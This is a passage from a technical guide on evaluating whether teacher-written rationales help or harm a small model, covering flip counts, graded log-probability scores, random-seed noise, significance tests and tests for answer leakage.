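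**Assume something about the overlap.** The upper limit requires a strange pattern, in which no question is right both times or none is wrong both times. Real questions vary in difficulty, and a question that is easy without a rationale is usually easy with one. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, turn this intuition into a formula. If ρ is the correlation between being right without the rationale and being right with it, then

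h = A₀(1 − A₁) − ρ × √(A₀(1 − A₀)A₁(1 − A₁))

In the example, the harmful share is 0.148 − 0.163ρ. If the correlation ρ is at least zero, the harmful share is at most 14.8% instead of 19%. The results of Yang and colleagues imply a correlation of about 0.37 for Qwen 1.5B and 0.59 for Qwen 14B. With those values, the formula puts the harmful share between roughly 5% and 9%, and the actual share is 6%. But those correlations come from other models and another task, so using them here is only a guess. The full table gives the harmful share without an estimate of ρ.

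### Measuring harm by degree

A flip happens only when the prediction crosses from right to wrong or back. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90 without the rationale and 0.60 with it. The prediction is right both times, so the rationale counts as neutral, but it has made the model much less sure of the truth. A graded score picks this up:

score = log₂ P₁(y) − log₂ P₀(y)

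A rationale's effect, in bits, is log₂(P₁(y)/P₀(y)), where P₀(y) is the probability of the correct answer y without the rationale and P₁(y) is the probability with it. One bit means that the probability doubled, and minus one bit means that it halved. A rationale that lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60 scores −0.58 bits, so it is harmful by degree even though it doesn't change the model's answer.

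| Probability of the correct answer | Prediction | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 → 0.60 | right → right | neutral | −0.58 bits |
| 0.52 → 0.48, two options | right → wrong | harmful | −0.12 bits |
| 0.02 → 0.20, another option stays ahead | wrong → wrong | neutral | +3.32 bits |
| 0.40 → 0.45, three options | right → wrong | harmful | +0.17 bits |

The smallest probability change in the table flips the prediction because the model starts out close to undecided, while a tenfold increase doesn't flip it when the model starts out almost certain of another answer. In the last row, the label and the score conflict because the rationale makes the correct answer more probable but the prediction wrong. Without the rationale, the correct answer leads with 0.40 and the other two options have 0.30 each. The rationale rules out one of those two and moves most of its probability to the other,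 which then leads with 0.55.

The score is closely related to pointwise V-information, from Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*. V stands for a family of models, such as everything that fine-tuning can make out of BERT. Pointwise V-information measures how much an input x helps that family to predict the answer y:

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

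Computing PVI requires fine-tuning the model twice, once on empty inputs (g) and once on real inputs (g′), and comparing the probabilities the two versions give the correct answer. A rationale's contribution is the PVI of the question with the rationale minus the PVI of the question alone. The empty-input terms cancel, which leaves the score above, with P₀ from the model in condition A and P₁ from the model in condition B.

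V-information assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. Condition C breaks this assumption because the model never trained on rationales. A dataset also breaks it if its training rationales are answer-conditioned and its test rationales are not. In both cases the score is still a valid change in probability, but it no longer measures how much a model trained on such rationales could gain from them. *PrimeX* (2025), a dataset of people's opinions and their reasons, uses the score in this looser way. A prompted 7-billion-parameter model predicts a person's other answers with and without that person's explanation, and the score is often negative.

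The graded score also requires well-calibrated probabilities. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, for ten epochs. By the end, the V-information on test data had dropped to its lowest point while accuracy had fallen only slightly, because the models lost confidence in correct labels long before they predicted wrong ones. If the label-only model trains for too long and the rationale model doesn't, the graded score will make the rationales look more helpful for a reason unrelated to their content.

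A few items with large losses can dominate the mean score. A single item that falls from 0.90 to 0.001 loses 9.8 bits, about as much as seventeen items gain by rising from 0.60 to 0.90. The median and the share of negative scores are therefore worth reporting next to the mean. Items with very low scores are also worth reading, because some may be mislabelled. Ethayarajh and colleagues found wrong labels among the sentences with the lowest PVI in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A rationale that looks very harmful may have been right about a mislabelled question.

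*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar score, but its baseline is a restatement of the question and its answer that adds no new information, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." The score measures how much new support a rationale adds for the answer it goes with, even if that answer is wrong. A rationale that argues well for a wrong answer can therefore have a positive score and still be harmful.

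### The label belongs to a rationale and a model together

A rationale is beneficial, harmful or neutral only relative to a particular small model. The invented rationale in the Willie Davis example, "A position is a role, and roles belong to people," is neutral for a model that already classifies the question as human being. It is beneficial for a model that chooses entity without it and human being with it. It could even be harmful for a model that treats it as a definition and switches to TREC's description category.

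How well the labels transfer between models probably depends on the task. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared PVI scores for the same items across models and found correlations above 0.80 on SNLI but only between 0.40 and 0.65 on CoLA. They scored whole inputs rather than rationales, but a rationale's score is the difference between two such scores, so it may well be less stable across models.

Differences between models also show up in training results. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) had eleven teacher models write solutions to the same 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained five student models separately on each teacher's solutions. Performance varied widely across the 55 teacher-student pairings.

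The effect of reasoning also varies with model size. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, reasoning overturned 32.8% of Qwen 1.5B's right answers but only 7.3% of Qwen 14B's, while the share of wrong answers it corrected rose only from 29.9% to 36.5%. Each model wrote its own reasoning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of worse text from that of worse use of the text. Human ratings are a poor substitute for testing rationales on the small model, since judges in Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, rated some texts as helpful that had misled the model.

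A team that saves these labels should store them with the name of the small model, the training condition and the random seed. If it swaps BERT for a larger model, it has to run both conditions again and rebuild the table. Removing rationales labeled "harmful" for one model from a dataset may remove some that would help another.

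## Telling real effects from training randomness

The 60 harmful flips in the invented example came from comparing two separately trained models, and some of them would have appeared even without rationales. A random seed determines the starting weights of the new classification layer, the order of the training examples and which connections the software switches off at each step to limit overfitting. Two runs with different seeds end with slightly different weights, which can change the model's answer on items where it is nearly undecided. If the label-only run happened to get such an item right and the rationale run got it wrong, the rationale is counted as harmful even if it had no effect.

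### How often two identical runs disagree

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, measured this noise by fine-tuning BERT-base twice, changing only the seed. They treated the second model as an update of the first and counted harmful flips on seven text-classification tasks.

| Task | First copy | Second copy | Harmful flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.17% | 91.63% | 1.95% |
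| QQP | 90.76% | 90.56% | 2.32% |
| QNLI | 91.07% | 90.65% | 2.35% |
| MNLI | 83.82% | 83.55% | 3.56% |
| MRPC | 86.03% | 86.03% | 4.17% |
| CoLA | 82.26% | 82.93% | 4.41% |
| RTE | 67.15% | 63.18% | 11.43% |
| Average | 84.61% | 84.08% | 4.31% |

On MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, accuracy did not change, but 4.17% of the items went from right to wrong and as many went from wrong to right. RTE has only about 2,500 training examples, and the second copy was four points worse on it, so some of the flips there reflect a weaker model. Without RTE, average accuracy changes by 0.04 points and harmful flips still average 3.1%.

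Xie and colleagues also replaced BERT-base with BERT-large, which has about three times as many parameters, and harmful flips averaged 4.57%. A new seed had produced nearly as many, so that figure alone doesn't show that the larger model caused them. It is just as easy to blame rationales for flips that a new seed would also have produced.

Other studies of encoders found similar results. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, found that two BERT-base runs with different fine-tuning seeds gave different answers on about 8% of MNLI items, while their accuracies differed by 0.1 points. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa-large with five seeds. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, two runs agreed on 94.78% of items, so about 2.6% flipped each way. The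 standard deviation of accuracy across the five seeds was 0.24 points.

For larger models, published flip counts often mix seed noise with other effects, such as a change of base model. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) compares Llama 1 and Llama 2 after fine-tuning both on the same task. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about how everyday scenes continue, accuracy went from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of the items were harmful flips, which the old model got right and the new one got wrong. On PIQA, which offers two ways of doing a practical task, 11.59% were harmful flips, again with accuracy almost flat. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, accuracy rose from 24.45% to 33.09%, but 8.49% of all items were harmful flips, about a third of those the old model had solved.

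Echterhoff and colleagues did not retrain Llama 1 with a new seed and count the flips, so it is unclear how much of the 10% comes from the new base model. They repeated one training setup with three seeds but report only that accuracy varied by about 0.1 points.

Echterhoff and colleagues also trained the new model to make fewer harmful flips. At each token of the training text, the model being trained imitates the old model if it predicts that token wrongly and the original new model if it predicts it correctly. This cut the HellaSwag flips by 40% and raised accuracy by 6.6 points, perhaps because the trained model combines knowledge from both models. The method helped much less where the new model was far better than the old one. The label-only model could presumably serve as the old model for a small model trained on rationales, though they did not try that.

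When a model learns to write out its reasoning, even its accuracy can vary substantially with the random seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a 36-billion-parameter model, which uses about 4 billion parameters per token, on Greek reasoning written mostly by other language models. Three runs that differed only in seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. In the lowest-scoring run, the model did not answer in the requested form on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had spent weeks interpreting score differences between training sets that were all smaller than the 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs. Three runs give only a loose estimate of the spread, and other models may vary less.

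Fixing the seed does not solve the problem of training randomness. In *AQLoRA* (2026), three fine-tuning runs with the same seed had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, compared with 0.25 for six runs with different seeds, because some GPU calculations vary between runs. Even without this noise, the comparison would still depend on the chosen seed.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is the standard way to decide whether a difference in accuracy on the same items could be chance. It uses only the flips. If the two models were equally accurate in general, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With B beneficial and H harmful flips, the statistic, as Stata's *Approximate statistical tests for comparing binary classifier error rates using h2oml* (2025) gives it, is

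χ² = (B − H)² / (B + H)

In the example, B is 90 and H is 60, so χ² = 30² / 150 = 6.0. A value at least this large would come up by chance about 1.4% of the time (p ≈ 0.014). Some versions subtract 1 from the difference before squaring because flips come in whole numbers, which gives χ² ≈ 5.6 and p ≈ 0.018.

A 95% interval for the net effect over N items is

(B − H)/N ± 1.96 × √(B + H − (B − H)²/N) / N

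which here is 3.0 ± 2.4 points, or from +0.6 to +5.4. Someone who had only the two accuracies, 78% and 81%, and treated them as coming from separate sets of questions would get an interval from −0.5 to +6.5 and could not rule out zero. Saving the predictions item by item therefore makes the comparison more precise at no cost.

A team can use the test to judge whether these two trained models would differ on new questions of the same kind, but not to predict what would happen if it trained them again. In *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, Dietterich (1998) advises using the test only where the variation from training is small, although he recommends it for methods that can practically be run only once.

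*Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) found no significant difference between a fine-tuned Llama and a fine-tuned Mistral on one dataset (McNemar's test, p = 0.51). The test used predictions from one seed, but only one of the four Llama runs had trained successfully. If the test had used a failed run, it would almost certainly have found a large difference in Mistral's favour.

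The random seed usually has little effect on the average accuracy of BERT-size encoders. Zhong and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 points, so a three-point gain would probably survive retraining. But the standard deviation in the Greek experiment was 4.4 points. With that much variation, reliably detecting a three-point gain would take about 45 runs per condition, according to the formula that Kirouane and Petrocheilos use.

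### A seed control

A team that can do one more run should retrain the label-only model with a new seed and compare the two label-only models in the same way. Suppose in the example, 35 items go from wrong to right and 35 from right to wrong.

| | Rationales against label-only | Label-only against label-only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial flips | 90 | 35 | 55 |
| Harmful flips | 60 | 35 | 25 |
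| Net | +30 | 0 | +30 |

The gain in accuracy looks real. Training with rationales added 30 correct answers, while two label-only runs would typically differ by only about √70, or 8, if each of the 70 flips between them went either way by chance. But more than half of the harmful flips may be unrelated to the rationales.

The figure of 25 items harmed by rationales is only an estimate, because the control count of 35 is a single random draw. Xie and colleagues compared 20 BERT-base models with 20 others on MRPC, 400 pairs in all, and found that harmful flips averaged 4.30% with a standard deviation of 1.53 points. With that much variation, the control count could easily have been 20 or 50.

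Subtraction would also be imprecise with a perfect control. Suppose that the label-only model gets an item right in a share p of its training runs, and the model with rationales in a share q. With one run of each, the chance of a harmful flip is p(1 − q). Between two label-only runs it is p(1 − p). Subtracting gives

p(1 − q) − p(1 − p) = p(p − q)

Subtracting the harmful flips expected from a new seed from those expected with rationales can understate the harm rationales do, but on average it can't overstate it. A harmful flip is an item that the label-only model gets right and the comparison model gets wrong. If the chance of getting an item right is p with label-only training and q with rationales, the real loss is p − q, but the subtraction gives p(p − q). When rationales help on an item, q is larger than p, so the result is negative and cancels harm on other items. For example, suppose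 the label-only model gets each of 20 items right half the time, and rationales lower that to 10% on ten items and raise it to 90% on the other ten. The expected number of harmful flips is 5 with rationales and 5 with a new seed, so the subtraction shows no harm, even though rationales made the model much worse on ten items.

It also doesn't show which items were noise. About 35 of the 60 "harmful" rationales may have done no harm, but someone who reads all 60 will find something to criticise in many of them. Leaving out the items that flipped in the control helps only a little. An item that the label-only model gets right in 80% of its runs has a 64% chance of being right in both control runs, so it will usually look stable.

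Condition C adds the rationale only at test time, so it avoids this problem for a given model, but a model from a different label-only run might respond differently to the same rationale.

### Several runs per condition

A more reliable procedure is to train the model several times under each condition and count how often it gets each item right. The test rationales should stay the same across runs, since the aim is to label those particular rationales. If the model gets an item right in 5 of 5 label-only runs but only 1 of 5 rationale runs, that item's rationale is harmful. If the counts are 3 of 5 and 2 of 5, the item is undecided.

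Fisher's exact test can set the cut-off. Six of the ten runs got the first item right. If those six were distributed at random between the two conditions, a split at least as uneven as 5 and 1 would occur 4.8% of the time.

| Right without rationale | Right with rationale | p | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.008 | harmful |
| 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.048 | harmful |
| 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.048 | harmful |
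| 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.17 | undecided |
| 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.21 | undecided |
| 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.00 | undecided |
| 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.048 | beneficial |
| 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | neutral |

"Undecided" has to stay separate from "neutral" because five runs miss many real effects. If rationales lower the chance of getting an item right from 90% to 30%, this rule labels the item harmful only about 37% of the time, and most of the remaining cases end up undecided.

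The analysis also needs a rule for runs that fail to train, because a failed rationale run adds a wrong answer to nearly every item's count. A team that would notice the failure on validation data and train again can leave the run out, but it should report how often each condition failed, since a higher failure rate with rationales would also be an effect of the rationales.

The extra runs can also reduce the noise in the deployed system. When Xie and colleagues replaced BERT-base with a majority vote of five retrained copies instead of a single one, harmful flips fell from 4.31% to 1.90%. The vote requires running five models for every question, but on MRPC they got a similar benefit from one model by training 20 and choosing the one whose predictions differed least from the others'.

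### A thousand tests at once

Labelling 1,000 items at a 5% cut-off would produce fewer than 50 false labels, because items that a model always gets right or always gets wrong can't receive one. In the example, 35 seed flips each way is what 140 items would produce if the label-only model's answer to each were a coin toss. If rationales had no effect on those items, five runs per condition would give each a 2.1% chance of a false label, or about three false labels in total. That is tolerable when dozens of items get a label, but not when only five do.

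The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure directly controls the expected share of false labels. It sorts the items by p-value and accepts the first k, where k is the largest rank at which the p-value is no more than k/1,000 times the chosen share. With five runs per condition, the smallest possible p-value is 0.008, so for a 5% share the procedure accepts either at least 159 items or none. With ten runs, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.00001, and the procedure can accept a single item.

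Zhong and colleagues ran into this limit when they looked for items on which BERT-large was worse than BERT-base. Using ten separately pretrained models of each size, they found none with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With their own method, they estimated that such items made up at least 1.2% of the total.

To apply Zhong and colleagues' method to rationales, a researcher would train six models on labels alone and six with rationales, then find the share of items whose rate of correct answers is, say, at least 40 points lower in the rationale group. Next, the researcher would shuffle the models into two mixed groups, each with three of each kind, and find the share again. The mixed groups have the same make-up, so any difference between them is noise. Subtracting the second share from the first gives a minimum for the share of items that rationales make worse. When Zhong and colleagues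 compared their smallest BERT with their largest, the two shares were 4.22% and 0.35%, so the larger model was worse on at least 3.87% of items.

This method can be useful with as few as two models of each kind, but it estimates only how many items get worse. Identifying those items requires more runs.

### When the small model samples its answers

A model that writes a rationale before answering usually samples its words at random, so its answer to the same question can change without any retraining, while an encoder that picks a label gives nearly the same answer every time. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) shows how much this can matter. It compares two ways of prompting a 27-billion-parameter model, with no fine-tuning, on 1,162 questions about cause and effect. With one sampling seed, the better prompt led by 12.8 points of F1, a score that combines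 precision and recall. With another it led by 4.0, and the difference in correct answers (32 against 22) was not significant.

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word, does not fully remove this noise. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, used it to run an 8-billion-parameter model twice on 200 mathematics problems, with no further training. Between the two runs, nine answers changed from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Most such flips came from the server processing many requests together, which slightly changes the arithmetic. In a separate test, sending the requests one at a time cut the flips from 16 to 4.

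Drawing many answers per problem works better. When Xu and colleagues drew 128 answers to each problem and recorded how often it was solved, the untrained model appeared to lose one problem and learn none. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) distinguishes noise due to sampled answers from noise due to the choice of questions. Averaging over more answers reduces only the first, which was typically the larger when he compared pairs of models on the same questions, so extra samples can make a comparison much more sensitive.

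Sampling more answers from each model does not replace training more models. Ten answers from each of five models are five observations of the training process, so each model's success rate on an item should count once. If all fifty answers go into Fisher's test as though they were independent, the test will flag effects on items that a retrained model would treat differently.

Xu and colleagues' results show why it matters to repeat both evaluation and training. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on its own rationales, keeping those that reached the correct answer. Accuracy rose by 5.6 points on 1,163 problems chosen for being near the edge of its ability, but 106 problems went from mostly solved to mostly unsolved. Without fine-tuning, about 8 did, so decoding noise explains little of the loss. But that comparison doesn't measure how many problems would switch between solved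 and unsolved from one training run to another. When they repeated a similar method, which kept the rationales that agreed with the model's most common answer, one seed gained 4.0 points of accuracy and another lost 2.8.

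## Checking whether the rationale gives the answer away

Leakage occurs when a rationale states or implies an answer, so the small model can use the answer and ignore the reasoning. For example, if a rationale ends with "so the answer is B", a small model that copies this sentence would do just as well with any other reasoning before it. Repeated training runs can show that rationales changed an answer, but the change may come only from leakage.

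If the small model copied the teacher on every item, the quality of the reasoning would have no influence on the flips. A beneficial flip would occur wherever the teacher was right and the label-only model wrong, and a harmful flip wherever the reverse was true, so

net effect = A_T − A₀

where A_T is the teacher's accuracy and A₀ the label-only model's. In the invented example, a small model that copied everything would gain its three points if the teacher were 81% accurate.

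Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, came close to this extreme without any fine-tuning. They gave four weaker models a stronger model's complete reasoning on AIME competition problems. The weaker models solved between 16% and 46% of the problems on their own, but with the reasoning their accuracy came within 0.17 points of the stronger model's on average.

Leakage matters when someone claims that the reasoning helped, because worthless reasoning with the same last sentence would have given the same result. It also matters where the teacher is unreliable, for example on a dataset with its own labelling conventions, because a model that copies the teacher's answers will repeat its mistakes. Otherwise, a team that only wants accurate answers can ignore leakage, although it could then ask the teacher for the answer alone and pay for fewer tokens. All of this assumes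 that the test rationales were written without access to the correct answers.

### Four tests

Suppose the rationale for the Willie Davis question ends by stating the answer: "A position is a role, and roles belong to people. So the answer is human being." Each test changes the small model's input.

| Test | What the small model reads |
|---|---|
| Rationale only | A position is a role, and roles belong to people. So the answer is human being. |
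| Teacher's bare answer | What position did Willie Davis play in baseball? The answer is human being. |
| Rationale from another item | What position did Willie Davis play in baseball? A river has a location, and locations are places. So the answer is place. |
| Answer statement removed | What position did Willie Davis play in baseball? A position is a role, and roles belong to people. |

The third test reuses the model trained with rationales and swaps the text only at test time. Each of the other three tests needs a new model, trained and tested on the same kind of input.

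The first check is how often a model given only the rationale reproduces the teacher's answer. If it does no better than guessing, the small model can't be copying the answer from the rationale. A high rate, though, doesn't show that copying happened. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that a T5 model could recover the answer from human explanations about 85% of the time on CoS-E and about 97% on e-SNLI. They don't consider this a fault, since a good explanation should point to its conclusion.

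Searching the rationales for words that name the label takes less work than using a trained model, but it misses more leakage. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found such words in 5.6% of expert-written explanations and 8% of novice-written ones. A search would not flag "roles belong to people", which contains no category name. Trained models miss some leakage too. Three researchers on the Hase team judged 600 explanations and found leakage in 87 of the 214 that T5 had marked as clean.

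The rationale-only model can also show whether labels in the teacher's prompt leaked into the rationales. Dhaini and colleagues gave their teachers the correct labels, and the resulting explanations helped fine-tuned encoders but mostly did not help prompted language models. Leakage could produce this pattern if the wording hinted at the label in subtle ways that a model has to learn to detect, but training on useful text could produce it too. Comparing the rationale-only model's accuracy with the teacher's accuracy without the labels would help separate the two causes. If the rationale-only model is far more accurate, the labels probably leaked through the prompt.

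The bare-answer test measures what the reasoning adds to the verdict. If the bare answer produces the same accuracy and mostly the same flips, the reasoning added nothing measurable. If the full rationale does better, the reasoning helps, perhaps because a weak argument makes the small model less likely to follow the teacher's verdict. If the bare answer does better, the reasoning is a distraction. *Generated Knowledge Prompting* (Liu et al.) includes a baseline of this kind.

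An explanation that only gives away the answer can be hard to beat. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had a language model read explanations of a classifier's decisions and then predict its decisions on new texts. To stop the language model from classifying the texts itself, they replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0". They then added a fake explanation method that only linked each label to its real name, such as "surgeon". The fake method scored higher than every real method of the same type, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

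If the small model keeps its old predictions in the swapped-rationale test, it is ignoring the rationale. If it follows the other item's answer, it is copying. If its accuracy falls to about the label-only level, that suggests it detects the mismatch and relies on the question. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) ran a related check on synthetic data with eight possible answers and reports that accuracy fell to between 8% and 17% when each rationale came with a random answer, against 12.5% for guessing. But a rationale consisting only of a leaked answer would cause the same drop, so this result can't separate copying from reasoning.

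The team can avoid this problem by swapping in a rationale from a different question to which the teacher gave the same answer. If the small model does as well with a rationale about another person as with the one about Willie Davis, it is using only the answer. This works for fixed categories like TREC's but less well for multiple-choice questions, where option B differs from question to question.

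Other substitute text can rule out simpler reasons for a gain, such as longer input. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, explanations worked better than a random sentence from the post being labeled. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) applied the same idea to training targets by shuffling the rationales that a model learned to write.

### Removing the answer statement

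If removing the answer statement from the rationale lowers accuracy to the label-only level, the small model was copying the answer. Wang and Wei (2026) ran this test on prompted models in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* They deleted every sentence that declared an answer, which removed between 3% and 11% of the words. Accuracy did not change significantly on MMLU-Pro or a set of medical exam questions, and it fell by about half a point on a set of logic questions. Topic-matched Wikipedia passages of similar length gave almost no gain, so the rationales' benefit came from more than their topic.

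Wang and Wei also replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one. Accuracy dropped, but the models chose that wrong option only 6–8% of the time, so copying explains little of the gain in their experiments. This result may not carry over to fine-tuning, because a small model trained on thousands of rationales ending in an answer has had far more opportunity to learn to copy.

Passing this test doesn't prove that a model follows the reasoning, either. In one of Wang and Wei's comparisons on MMLU-Pro, accuracy was 49.9% without a rationale and 84.2% with one. It was still 83.5% when the rationale's sentences were shuffled and 69.6% when all its words were shuffled. Most of the benefit came from the words and short phrases, whatever their order. Similarly, the word "people" in the stripped Willie Davis rationale is enough to suggest "human being".

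How much the explicit answer matters depends on the task and on whether the model can continue the reasoning before answering. Cheng and colleagues cut a stronger model's reasoning into ten segments, gave weaker models more and more of them, and made them answer at once. On AIME, 94.5% of first correct answers came only when the text already contained the correct answer. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% came before that point, partly because the weaker models already knew some of the answers. When they let the weaker models continue the reasoning on AIME, 88% of first correct answers came before the supplied text contained the answer. An encoder that only outputs a label always has to answer at once, so it is probably the small model most likely to copy the answer on calculation tasks.

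Deleting the last sentence of a rationale is not enough to remove the answer, because a teacher that has seen the answer tends to state it early, as Lee and colleagues found in the mathematics experiment. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) uses a language model to mask every mention of the answer, including equivalent forms, except where the text restates the question. Masking also damages the text, so the test should include a control that masks the same number of random words. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), masking the answer made a model's confidence a somewhat better predictor of whether it was right, while masking random words made its confidence a worse predictor.

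A version of this test can compare teachers. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, ranked 12 models by how much their partial reasoning helped two much weaker ones. The ranking stayed largely the same when they counted only the text before the correct answer first appeared, with an average rank correlation of 0.84. They used only problems that all the stronger models had solved, so the ranking doesn't cover how badly a teacher misleads a small model when the teacher is wrong.

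### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

The tests above judge a set of rationales as a whole. Leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS, splits the items into two groups and measures the effect in each. Hase and colleagues designed it to judge how well explanations help an observer to predict a model's output, which they call simulatability. For each item they compute

d = 1(observer predicts ŷ from x and r) − 1(observer predicts ŷ from x)

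where x is the input, r the explanation and ŷ the output of the model that the explanation is about, whether or not that output is correct. An explanation leaks if the observer can predict ŷ from r alone. Then

LAS = ½ × (mean of d over leaking items + mean of d over non-leaking items)

Weighting the two groups equally keeps the leaking group, which is usually larger, from dominating the average. The observer is a T5 model. Hase and colleagues randomly hid either the input or the explanation from it during training, so one model could make all three predictions.

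Replacing ŷ in d with the correct answer adapts LAS to flips, so that the mean of d in each group is that group's net effect. Leakage should still refer to the teacher's answer. If it referred to the correct answer, a rationale that gave away a wrong answer would count as non-leaking, and the copied mistakes would be counted in the non-leaking group.

Suppose that in the invented example a rationale-only model recovers the teacher's answer from 600 of the 1,000 rationales.

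| Rationales | Items | Beneficial | Harmful | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the teacher's answer | 600 | 80 | 45 | +5.8 points |
| Do not reveal it | 400 | 10 | 15 | −1.25 points |
| All | 1,000 | 90 | 60 | +3.0 points |

The adjusted score is ½ × (5.8 − 1.25), or about +2.3 points, compared with a raw gain of 3.0. The two rows are more useful than their average because they show that the whole gain comes from rationales that reveal the teacher's answer, as do three quarters of the harmful flips.

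The −1.25 is too small to show that the non-leaking rationales do harm. The seed control produced 70 flips between two label-only models, or about 28 per 400 items if they were spread evenly. The non-leaking group has only 25 flips, so its 400 rationales may have had no effect. The leaking group has 125 flips, compared with about 42 expected from a new seed alone.

Even so, the split doesn't prove that leakage caused the gain. Teachers may state their answers plainly on easy questions and hedge on hard ones, so the two groups can differ in difficulty as well as leakage. The rationale-only model also makes mistakes, and on a yes-or-no task it will recover about half of the answers by guessing.

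LAS is unstable when nearly all rationales leak the answer. If 97% of them leak, as in e-SNLI, the remaining 3% get half the weight. Hase and colleagues' score for the human explanations in e-SNLI was 4.3 points, with a 95% interval of about two points either way. For two of their models, the interval was more than four points either way. If every rationale leaks, the mean for non-leaking rationales is undefined, because there are none to average. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem after adding "The answer is True" or its opposite to rationales for yes-or-no questions.

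Hase and colleagues also found that LAS correlated poorly with readers' ratings of explanations, and that the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer. Asking people to pick out good rationales may therefore favour the ones that make the answer easiest to copy.

### REV

REV, the score by Chen and colleagues that compares a rationale with a restatement of the question and answer, approaches the problem differently. The restatement b already contains the answer, so a rationale that only repeats the answer should earn nothing. The formula is

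REV = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

g and g′ are two fine-tuned T5 models. One reads the rationale and the restatement, and the other reads only the restatement. Each assigns a probability to y, the answer that the rationale is meant to support. A negative score means the rationale doesn't support that answer.

On the commonsense questions of ECQA, bare restatements got low REV scores but high scores from LAS and from the plain difference in accuracy. REV also ranked four sources of rationales in the same order as human judges. But REV doesn't track whether the answers are right. When Chen and colleagues scored the reasoning of two large models, LaMDA averaged higher than GPT-3 (0.99 versus 0.92), though fewer of its answers were correct (59% versus 77%).

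Jiang and colleagues found that REV can give high scores to the leakage it was meant to discount. On StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, a bare statement of the correct answer scored 0.147, while facts from human annotators scored −0.038. On ECQA, where the options change with each question, REV ranked the same kinds of text sensibly. REV also tends to score rationales low when the restatement already makes the answer obvious. Human explanations in e-SNLI averaged only 0.08, compared with 0.79 in ECQA. Chen and colleagues attribute the low e-SNLI score to formulaic explanations such as "A implies B", but the restatement in that task also spells out the relation between the sentences.

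The score also depends on the models that compute it, as Chen and colleagues point out. A different architecture can give different scores, and because they trained their models on human rationales, poor training rationales produce a poor metric. A team whose rationales all come from a language model may have no human ones to train on.

### Later metrics and their scoring models

RORA, the alternative from Jiang and colleagues, tries to keep the scoring model from using leaked answers. A very simple classifier reads only the rationales, and the method marks the words it relies on most. The idea is that a model too weak to follow an argument can succeed only through shortcuts. A second model rewrites the marked words to suit each possible answer. The scoring model then trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that changes between them. The final score is the gain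 in log-probability over a model that sees only the question.

On StrategyQA, the human facts scored 0.115 with RORA, the same facts with the answer added scored 0.119, and the answer alone scored 0.038. Measured by the plain difference in accuracy, the answer alone scored 0.406 and the human facts only 0.138. RORA's scores for individual rationales correlated with human ratings at 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. However, RORA is complex, and too strong a penalty makes the scoring model also discard useful content. The scale of the scores also depends on the scoring model. With DeBERTa in place of T5, the human facts scored 0.381.

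*Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) scores each step of a rationale by removing it and measuring the change in log-probability of the model's verdict on whether a news claim is real or fake. In rationales that reached the correct verdict, on average 42.85% of the steps made that verdict less likely, and most steps had almost no effect. If two steps reach the same conclusion, removing either one alone changes little, so the method can miss their value, and a rationale that states its answer twice could seem to consist mostly of useless steps.

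Prompting a language model to act as the scoring model avoids training one, but Poché and colleagues found that the prompted model may ignore the explanations. When it could see the real class names, it often matched the classifier on more than 70% of texts without any explanation or example. The classifier had got half of the test texts wrong, so always choosing the correct class would have scored 50%. To match it on more than 70%, the prompted model must have shared at least 40% of its mistakes. Adding explanations of the three kinds they tried, including free-text rationales, brought only small gains with three of the four language models, and the effect reversed with the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B.

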